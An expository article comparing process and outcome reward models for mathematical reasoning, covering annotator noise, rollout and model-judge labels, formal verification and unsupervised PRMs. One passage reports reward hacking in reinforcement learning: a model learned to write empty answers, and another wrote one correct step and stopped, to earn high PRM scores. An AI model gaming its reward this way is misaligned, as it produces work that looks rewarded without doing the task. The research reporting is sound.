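Random scoring errors shrink a true difference by a predictable amount. Let t be the true share of flawed solutions. Let s be the annotators' sensitivity, the share of flawed solutions they flag, and c their specificity, the share of sound solutions they pass. The share they flag in total is

m = s × t + (1 − c)(1 − t)

For two systems judged by the same annotators, subtracting one such equation from the other gives

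m₁ − m₂ = (s + c − 1)(t₁ − t₂)

Suppose one system's true trace error rate is 10% and the other's is 5%, and annotators catch 60% of flawed solutions and pass 97% of sound ones. They will flag 8.7% of the first system's solutions and about 5.9% of the second's. The measured gap is 2.85 points instead of 5, because the annotators' errors multiply the true gap by 0.60 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.57. If annotators err with the same probability η on flawed and sound solutions, this factor becomes 1 − 2η, as it does for random flips in training labels.

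The ranges that Uesato and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of this factor for DeepMind's annotators. Suppose two annotators err independently of each other and equally often on every system's solutions. Write f for the false-alarm rate, 1 − c, and b for the share of solutions that both annotators flag. Then b = s²t + f²(1 − t), and eliminating t gives

b = (s + f) × m − s × f

The ten systems should therefore lie on a straight line when b is plotted against m. A line fitted to the ten published pairs gives a sensitivity of about 41% and a false-alarm rate of about 2.6%, so the factor is about 0.38. On this estimate, the annotators missed more than half of the flawed solutions, and a true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 4 points.

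The estimate shouldn't be taken too literally. The line depends on very small counts, and it implies a true trace error rate of about 45% for the system trained only on final answers, which seems high for grade-school problems. If the factor of 0.38 is anywhere near right, though, the measured gap between the ORM and the PRM is very weak evidence. Allowing for chance as well, it is compatible with a true gap of anything from about 5 points in the ORM's favour to about 10 in the PRM's. Dividing by 0.38 increases the estimated gap and its margin of error by the same proportion.

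Scoring errors can also create a gap where none exists. The formula assumes that annotators treat both systems' solutions alike, but DeepMind took its training labels and its evaluation labels from the same pool of people. If they marked some harmless habit of the generator as an error, the PRM could have learned to avoid solutions with that habit. Suppose 4% of solutions are truly flawed with either reward model and annotators catch 41% of these, but they wrongly flag 3% of the sound solutions chosen by the ORM and only 2% of those chosen by the PRM. The measured trace error rates would then be 4.5% and 3.6%, a gap almost exactly the size of the published one.

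A program can score final answers without annotator noise, and Uesato and colleagues found little difference on this measure too. The final-answer error rate was 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, a gap of about nine problems out of 1,319. After reinforcement learning with each reward model, the ORM had a slightly lower error rate, 12.7% against 12.9%. Noisy scoring can't explain why these gaps are so small, although noisy training labels might.

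Scoring by final answers misses improvements in the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* compares a small model rewarded only for correct answers with one rewarded for its reasoning, which a reward model grades against a rubric for each problem. It measures the share of 2024 AIME competition problems that each model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. When only the answer had to be correct, the reasoning reward raised this share from 57.9% to 83.9%, a gain of 26 points. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the share rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, a gain of 36 points. Some of the additional gain may arise because the rubrics penalise the kinds of flaw that the stricter count is meant to exclude.

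### Answer labels on harder problems

An answer label misrepresents the reasoning whenever a flawed solution reaches the correct answer. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives an example from training data. Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model calculates the number of pages she read as 60 − 90 = −30, drops the minus sign, and correctly concludes that the remaining 120 pages will take four hours.

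Such cases become much more common as problems get harder. The table shows how often Zheng and colleagues found them in ProcessBench. The last column gives the sensitivity of the answer check when it is treated as an annotator looking for flawed solutions.

| Problems | Correct-answer solutions with a wrong step | Flawed solutions that the answer check catches |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 97% |
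| MATH | 18.8% | 84% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 76% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 66% |

The last column depends on the benchmark's equal mix of correct and wrong answers. If a generator got 80% of the Omni-MATH problems right, and half of the solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step, the answer check would catch only a third of the flawed solutions, because most of them would have correct answers. A stronger generator can therefore make answer labels less informative about reasoning unless its reasoning improves along with its answers.

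The ProcessBench solutions came from Qwen and Llama models released up to 2024, and current models may reason more soundly. The most careful recent count is for physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step.

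Most of these false steps did little harm. Eight were in explorations that the model abandoned or mistakes that it repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't change the requested result. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. One of these was in a problem about whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge would raise or lower a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency would go down, but the reason it gave concerned the amplitude.

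The error rate of these answer labels is therefore 16% if any false step counts and about 1% if only a failure of the main argument does. Neither figure is directly comparable with ProcessBench's, because Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing justification as an error, whereas ProcessBench's experts could. The count of 24 is also uncertain. Physicists labelled about three quarters of all the solutions, two language models debated every one, and the lead author settled the conflicts, including 16 of these 24 cases. Reference answers were also available during labelling, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss when the answer was right.

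A figure for mathematics is lower. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) graded the reasoning in 996 solutions with correct answers, written by 14 models including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Of these, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less out of 10. A language model judged the steps, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.64, where 1 is perfect). The score also penalises solutions that are much longer or shorter than the reference, so a low score doesn't always mean that a step is wrong. A solution with a wrong step could also score above 3.

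On some problems, strong models still reach correct answers through faulty reasoning quite often. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions that a smaller model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were selected for this difficulty, the rates on ordinary competition problems should be lower.

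Answer labels can also mark correct solutions as wrong, because the answer key may contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues judged the reference answer incorrect or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert audit of physics benchmarks, reports that in many cases a model's solution was correct but the reference solution was not. An ORM trained with such a key would learn to give low scores to some correct solutions.

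Experts agree less about where a solution first goes wrong when the problem is harder, so harder problems do not clearly favour process supervision. It isn't known whether step labels or outcome labels get worse faster as problems get harder, because no study has measured both error rates on the same solutions.

### A large PRM in place of annotators

To compare the two kinds of supervision on identical sets of solutions, Lightman and colleagues again used their large PRM as the labeller instead of people, and trained small reward models on its verdicts. The small models' base models had used about 200 times less computing power in pretraining than GPT-4, the base of the large PRM. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and each solution received three sets of labels:

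- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first wrong step
- a label for the whole solution from the large PRM, which is correct only if every step passes
- a label from checking the final answer.

Lightman and colleagues counted a step as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative. They call this threshold arbitrary, but set it low because the PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels. Suppose the PRM gives the steps of a five-step solution negative probabilities of 2%, 5%, 30%, 4% and 10%. The first two steps are then labelled correct and the third wrong, the last two get no label, and the whole solution is labelled wrong. With a 50% threshold, the whole solution would have been labelled correct.

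The small models trained on step labels most often picked a solution with the right answer out of 500, whatever the size of the training set. Models trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels came second, noticeably ahead of those trained on final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between these two to false positives, solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the large PRM can reject and an answer check can't. They consider the large PRM's whole-solution labels the fairer baseline for outcome supervision because they think MATH probably exaggerates the problem of false positives, but they leave the choice to the reader.

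This design removes disagreement among annotators. The large PRM labels the same text the same way every time, so the labels don't vary with fatigue or with how strict each annotator is. Its step labels and whole-solution labels come from the same judgments, so they are always consistent with each other. They differ mainly in that the step labels show where the first mistake is, which makes the experiment good evidence that knowing the location is useful.

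The design keeps the large PRM's errors, both those it learned and those it makes by itself. The people who labelled its training data were told to mark hard-to-check steps Bad, and the large PRM can pass that habit on to the small models. It also misses some mistakes, including one in a problem where Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts 5 favourable outcomes out of 30 and answers 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either one, so there are 10 favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The final-answer check correctly rejects this solution. If the large PRM gave the faulty step less than a 20% probability of being negative, the solution would pass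 under both of the large PRM's own labels.

The large PRM's mistakes also affect its whole-solution labels more than its step labels. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, it will mislabel about 20% of flawless 11-step solutions. In the step labels, each of these rejections adds one wrong label and removes the labels that would have followed, but any earlier labels stay correct. This difference in noise could explain some of the advantage of step labels over whole-solution labels. It can't explain their advantage over final-answer checks, which don't depend on the large PRM.

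With new human labels, the gap between step labels and final-answer checks would probably be smaller. Annotators' slips would add noise to the step labels but not to the program's answer checks. A small PRM may also learn more easily from a large PRM's labels than from a person's, because the large PRM works only from the text, while a person may have used a calculator or looked up a theorem. But people would catch some of the mistakes that the large PRM misses, which could widen the gap. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

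### The large models trained on human labels

OpenAI trained its large PRM on PRM800K, including the disagreements and mistakes in its labels. Lightman and colleagues compared it with an ORM trained on final answers. They tested both on recent American exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics that the models could not have seen. Each reward model picked one of 100 solutions per question. The PRM's pick had the right answer for 72.9% of the 234 questions and the ORM's for 63.8%, a difference of about 21 questions. The most common answer was right for 61.3%.

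Noise in the human step labels evidently did not eliminate the PRM's advantage, and annotator noise did not affect the scoring. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because the two reward models' training sets differed in size and in how OpenAI selected the solutions. The advantage also varied by subject. The PRM scored 86.7% in calculus and the ORM 68.9%, but they were only about 4 points apart on the competition problems.

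False positives in the ORM's training data don't seem to explain the whole gap either. Lightman and colleagues divided the MATH test problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them, and the PRM did better than the ORM in every group. The easiest group probably has few false-positive solutions, yet the ORM, unlike the PRM, got slightly worse there as the number of candidates grew, because it ranked some of the additional wrong solutions highest.

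### Whether an ORM already checks steps

DeepMind found little difference between its reward models, possibly because noisy labels hid an advantage of process supervision. Alternatively, the ORM may have learned to check steps without step labels.

Uesato and colleagues favour the second explanation. Their ORM scores every step, and they compared these scores with two sets of labels for the 913 steps in their validation set. The ORM agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps, but on only 77% with the final-answer labels, which are the kind it was trained on. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer to check it.

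Part of this difference follows from how the labels work. Suppose a ten-step solution makes its first mistake in step 6 and ends with a wrong answer. The step labels mark steps 1 to 5 as correct and the rest as wrong, while the answer label marks all ten as wrong. Even a perfect ORM could not predict the failure from the first five steps, because they contain no mistake. An ORM that had only learned to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer would score the first five steps high and the last five low, which agrees with every step label but only half of the answer labels.

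Uesato and colleagues therefore also compared the labels on the last step alone, where this problem disappears. There, the two kinds of label differ only if a solution has a correct answer and a wrong step. The ORM still agreed more often with the step labels, which suggests that it tended to reject such solutions despite its training. This is better evidence, but the validation set has only 162 solutions, and probably few of them had a correct answer and a wrong step.

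The way DeepMind trained its PRM also made a large difference between the PRM and the ORM unlikely. Because they had only 1,560 labelled solutions, Uesato and colleagues started the PRM from the finished ORM and trained it further at a twentieth of the earlier learning rate. The ORM had been trained on about 680,000 solutions, 96 for each of about 7,100 problems. The PRM was therefore a slightly adjusted ORM, and even perfect step labels might not have changed it much. Lightman and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their own results conflict with DeepMind's. In their experiments, a few step labels and many answer labels also led to about the same performance, and process supervision did better as the number of step labels grew.

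For grade-school problems, the second explanation has more support. Label noise makes DeepMind's trace error rates too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage for the PRM, but the comparison of final answers, which is free of label noise, shows hardly any advantage either. Uesato and colleagues warn that their finding may not apply to other domains, because it may depend on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers. This is true of GSM8K but not of Omni-MATH.

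More recent work suggests that outcome labels can teach a model to check steps if the training method forces it to look at them. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained a step scorer using only final-answer labels. They first tried setting a solution's probability of being wrong to the highest value after any step. The model soon learned to make a meaningful prediction only at the last step and gave a trivial value everywhere else, so it had turned into an ordinary ORM. They then used a weighted average. If pₜ is the predicted probability that the solution contains an error by step t, the probability for the whole solution is

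P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where wₜ is proportional to e^(pₜ/α)

The parameter α controls how strongly the average favours the steps with the highest error probabilities. Every step keeps some weight, so the early ones always affect the average. The resulting model was better at finding errors than earlier PRMs trained from final answers alone, but that comparison doesn't show whether it can match a PRM trained on human step labels.

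Fan and colleagues get step labels from outcome supervision in another way. Their reward model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict on each step and finally on the whole solution. Training rewards only the final verdict, so the step verdicts improve only if checking the steps helps the model judge the solution. But when a flawed solution has a correct answer, this training rewards the model for accepting it.

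## Automatic labels judged against human ones

A project can avoid most of the cost of human step labels by generating labels automatically. Researchers usually test automatic labels by comparing them with human ones, even though the human labels contain errors too.

### Eight endings for every step

A rollout label depends on whether a model can reach the right answer from that step. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had its models write six to eight solutions to each. A model then wrote eight new endings from every step, and a program checked their final answers. Under the "hard" rule, a step is correct if at least one of the eight endings reaches the right answer. Under the "soft" rule, the label is the share of endings that do. The team discarded all steps after the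 first one labelled wrong.

One solution in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, a paper from January 2026, shows how this can go wrong. The task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The model finds the factors 3 and 7, treats the remaining 481 as prime, and answers 3 + 481 = 484. But 481 is 13 × 37, so the answer should be 3 + 37 = 40. Suppose the eight endings from each step turned out like this:

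| Step | Endings that reach 40 | Soft label | Hard label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 10101 = 3 × 3367 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | correct | correct |
| 2. 3367 = 7 × 481 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | correct | correct |
| 3. 481 is prime | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | correct | wrong |
| 4. The largest prime factor is 481 | 0 of 8 | 0 | wrong | wrong |

Step 3 passes because one ending went back and factored 481, so the first error appears to be in step 4. A weaker model might have failed to factor 481 in all eight endings from step 2, and step 2 would then have counted as the first error even though it is correct.

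A step passes if at least one ending reaches the right answer, so writing more endings makes a sound step less likely to fail but a wrong step more likely to pass. Suppose a model writes eight endings for each step. If it repairs a wrong step in 10% of its endings, that step has a 57% chance of passing. If it can finish a correct but difficult solution only 10% of the time, a sound step has a 43% chance of being labelled wrong. Both steps lead to the right answer equally often, so the endings can't be used to distinguish them.

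The Qwen team tried stricter thresholds, requiring more of the eight endings to succeed before labeling a step correct, and its PRMs got worse as the threshold rose.

### Rollout labels compared with PRM800K

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, the paper behind the Epic50k dataset, compares rollout results with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K. Some steps that people had marked wrong still led to at least one correct answer, so the usual hard rule would have labeled them correct.

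The researchers therefore measured how much each step changed the model's chance of success:

contribution of a step = success rate after the step / success rate from the start

The method labelled a step wrong if the model's success rate after that step, divided by its success rate from the start, was 0.5 or lower. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time from the start but only 24% of the time after a certain step, the ratio is 0.4 and the step is labelled wrong, even though many solutions continuing from it succeed. The actual calculation also uses the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. People chose the threshold after checking a random sample, so these automatic labels still depend on some human judgement.

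The noise-aware paper compared rollout labels from seven models with the human labels on a PRM800K test subset, and they matched on only 61% to 67% of steps. In PRM800K's second phase, about 74% of the labelled steps are correct. If the test subset had a similar mix, marking every step correct would have matched the human labels more often than the rollouts did.

To improve the labels, the researchers had a second model read each successful ending, and they counted the ending as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step in question. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. They then trained a PRM on the corrected labels, had it rescore the training steps, and replaced labels that differed sharply from its scores. After three rounds, the PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench was 57.4, compared with 30.4 for a PRM trained on the original rollout labels.

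In the first of the paper's two case studies, the PRM trained on plain rollouts scored the claim that 481 is prime at 88.9 out of 100, while the final PRM scored it at 35.8. In the other, the first PRM gave only 40.3 to a step that converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10, which the researchers call correct. The result is right, but the line in their figure reads 2 × 3² + 1 × 3¹ + 1 = 18 + 3 + 2, where the last term on the left should be 2. Unless the slip is only in the figure, a strict annotator could also have marked that step wrong.

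Rollouts use a lot of computing. Epic50k took 260 hours on four GPUs, or about 75 seconds of GPU time for each of its 50,000 steps. That is nearly twice the 40 seconds that the labeller in PRM800K's sample record needed. But GPUs are easier to get than mathematicians, and they can run continuously.

The researchers had already reduced the computation by searching for the first error instead of testing every step in order. They started near the middle of a solution, at a point chosen according to the problem's difficulty, and then searched only the half that had to contain the error. This took 88 endings and about 34,000 tokens per faulty solution, compared with 262 endings and 96,000 tokens for testing the steps in order.

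### A model as the annotator

A model can also judge each step of a solution, as a human annotator would. The Qwen team compared this method with rollouts on the same 860,000 solutions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The team trained a third PRM on about 264,000 samples from PRM800K.

| Source of labels | ProcessBench, average F1 | Omni-MATH: first errors found | Omni-MATH: flawless solutions passed | Best-of-8 accuracy |
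|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 12% | 54% | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 46.5 | 22% | 95% | 65.3% |
| People | 56.5 | 30% | 86% | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best overall results on ProcessBench with less than a third of the data. The PRM trained on rollouts rejected nearly half of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, possibly because the model completing the rollouts often couldn't solve such hard problems. On GSM8K, where that model usually could solve the problems, the same PRM had the highest F1 of the three, at 74.0.

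The three PRMs rank in the reverse order when they are used to choose one of eight solutions and only the final answer is scored. The differences are small, though, and all three did worse than taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time.

The weakness of rollouts is clearest in solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. ProcessBench includes such solutions to problems from Omni-MATH. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier set of rollout labels, found the error in 1.2% of them, while the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels found it in 28.2%.

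The Qwen team then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on the first wrong step. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger set filtered in the same way, reached an average F1 of 73.5 and found 56.0% of the errors in Omni-MATH solutions that reached correct answers.

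A PRM trained on automatic labels can match human judgements better than one trained on human labels. The comparison doesn't show that the automatic labels were more accurate, because the PRM trained on them had far more training data. PRM800K and ProcessBench also use different rules for deciding that a step is wrong.

### Judging harder proofs

The Qwen team's larger PRM had an F1 of 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, but 37.3 on the newer, harder solutions in Hard2Verify.

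The best general models labelled the steps of these solutions more accurately than the specialised PRMs did. Of the 29 judges that Pandit and colleagues tested, GPT-5 had the highest balanced accuracy, 86.5%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 83.4%. The best open model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 78.1%, and the best specialised PRM 64.2%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Its balanced accuracy and F1 together imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. GPT-5's scores imply that it passed roughly 94% of the correct steps and caught roughly 79% of the wrong ones.

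Newer automatic judges catch more of the wrong steps. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as wrong if any run marked it wrong. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but it also accumulates false alarms. If each run independently rejected 3% of correct steps, the eight runs together would reject 22% of them.

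To reduce false alarms, Barkallah and colleagues had the model rewrite each proof as a set of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model checked the modules separately, and a final pass selected the objections that mattered. On Hard2Verify, this method found about as many errors as judging the original steps, with fewer false alarms. In one olympiad proof, a lemma showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d. The checker rejected a later module that treated this as proof that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, which doesn't follow because S could be {1, −2}.

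Researchers can also adjust a judge's strictness inside the model. On Hard2Verify, the method in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) scored 2.2 F1 points higher than a majority vote of eight verdicts and used about a seventh of the computation.

### One grade for the whole proof

For both models and people, locating an error is harder than noticing that a proof fails. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% at judging whole solutions but 70.6% at identifying the first wrong step. A project could therefore collect one human grade per proof instead of step labels.

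An automatic judge can reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. That fell to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if its explanation and the location of the error matched the experts' notes, so about a quarter of its rejections of invalid proofs were unsupported. Across all the models tested, this requirement lowered the balanced F1 by an average of 9 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best result, 65.1.

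A whole-proof grade alone would have hidden this problem, much as a final-answer check hides wrong steps. Grades with written reasons keep some of the information that step labels give. But a mismatch isn't always a model error, because the experts in the textbook-proof study by Fang and colleagues also often disagreed about the first error.

### Training without labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used neither step labels nor known answers. Their method relies on the probabilities that a language model gives to a plus or minus sign after each step. Suppose that, for a three-step solution, the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The possible verdicts then score as follows:

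| Verdict | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First error in step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| First error in step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| First error in step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.50 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.22 |

Gadetsky and colleagues scored about 13 solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. They trained a process reward model (PRM) to choose verdicts that made the whole group plausible. At first, giving every solution the same verdict, such as an error in step 1, could produce a high score, so they added a penalty to prevent this.

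The PRM's F1 was 58.3 on ProcessBench's GSM8K solutions and 39.8 on its Omni-MATH solutions. Scoring each solution separately with the same language model gave 49.8 and 26.6. The PRM averaged about 48 over all four problem sets. The Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels averaged 56.5, but the two PRMs started from different models.

When choosing one of eight solutions, the unsupervised PRM scored 60.1% and a PRM trained on human labels in the same set-up scored 60.0%. This is weak evidence that the automatic labels are as good as the human ones, because all ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

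The two PRMs differed more clearly in reinforcement learning. When Gadetsky and colleagues used the human-labelled PRM as the only reward for a 7-billion-parameter maths model, the model learned within 50 rounds to write empty or nearly empty answers, which the PRM scored highly. The same model trained normally when they used the unsupervised PRM instead. However, a general-purpose model eventually exploited the unsupervised PRM by writing one correct opening step and stopping.

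They then trained another PRM in the ordinary way, but on labels from the unsupervised one. The empty answers did not return. This suggests that the problem came from the pattern of the human labels, not the training method. Evidently, a PRM trained on human labels that are accurate on real solutions can still wrongly score text that no annotator saw.

Training the unsupervised PRM took 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for the supervised one. That is 10 more GPU-hours, but nobody has to label steps. Human labels still had an indirect influence, because the training solutions came from PRM800K, and OpenAI had selected many of those with a PRM trained on human labels.

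### Labels from proof checkers

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, took labels from programs that check logic. One of their examples has three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The task is to decide whether C follows. A model writes two steps:

1. A is true and A implies B, so B is true.
2. B is true and A implies B, so C is true.

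The program Z3 tests whether a step's premises could be true while its conclusion is false. This is impossible for step 1, so that step is correct. It is possible for step 2, which cites the wrong premise, so that step is wrong. A final-answer check would still have passed this solution, because C follows from the original premises.

Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps using Z3 for logic problems and the proof checker Isabelle for formal versions of school mathematics. They trained PRMs on these steps and tested them on ordinary written solutions from ProcessBench. The chance that a PRM scored a random correct step above a random wrong one rose from about 76% to 86% for one base model and from 67% to 77% for another. By their count, their labelling takes one model call per solution, while rollouts take eight per step, or 80 for a ten-step solution.

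Formal labels can make a PRM too strict. One solution rounds 245/45 = 5.444… to 5.44 while looking for a whole number between 4.2 and that value. The rounding can't affect the answer, which is 5, but training on formal labels lowered the PRM's score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68. Most human annotators would presumably accept the step.

Programs such as Lean check every step of a proof written in their formal language, so a person doesn't have to check the logic. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. For example, if the task is to find all solutions of x² + x = 0, Lean will accept a proof that x = −1 is a solution, even though x = 0 is one too.

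The link between the formal proof and the written one also needs checking. A model that translates a written proof may fill a gap, so that Lean accepts a step the original never justified. It may also mistranslate a sound step, which Lean then rejects. Barkallah and colleagues had a model compare their structured versions with the originals and repair any differences, but that comparison also depends on a model's judgement. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a model that writes the structured version alongside its prose and earns the full reward only if every step passes a formal check, though the check covers only the structured version.

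Lean also can't decide whether a step is clear enough for a reader or makes useful progress. Under PRM800K's instructions, both affect the label.

### What disagreement can prove

If automatic and human labels differ, either could be wrong. Let h be the share of steps that people mislabel and d the share on which the two sets of labels differ. The error rate of the automatic labels must then lie between |d − h| and d + h. If people mislabel 10% of steps, the limits are:

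| Disagreement with human labels | Possible error rate of automatic labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% to 15% |
| 10% | 0% to 20% |
| 15% | 5% to 25% |
| 35% | 25% to 45% |

In the first two rows, the disagreement is no higher than the human error rate, so human mistakes could account for all or much of it. In the third row, the automatic labels must contain some errors, but they could still be better than the human ones. The automatic labels are certain to be worse only when the disagreement is more than twice the human error rate.

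The rollout labels in the noise-aware paper differed from PRM800K's human labels on at least a third of steps, so they were less accurate than the human labels unless people had mislabelled more than about 17% of steps. Some of the disagreement may come from PRM800K's rule of counting true but hard-to-check steps as wrong, but the evidence against plain rollouts is fairly strong.

The evidence is much less clear for the best model judges. Pandit and colleagues did not publish a human error rate for Hard2Verify, so there is no way to tell how much of GPT-5's disagreement with the labels is due to errors by GPT-5. A later judge that scored a few points higher might be finding more errors or just matching the annotators' habits more closely.

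Independently confirmed errors provide a better test. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later disclosed. A judge that misses one of these errors has clearly made a mistake. The set is less useful for counting false alarms, because an objection that matches no disclosed error may still be correct.

It would also help to have experts recheck the steps where a judge and the human labels disagree, but this can't catch mistakes they share. Hard2Verify allowed its annotators to use language models, so some of its labels may contain the same mistakes the models make.
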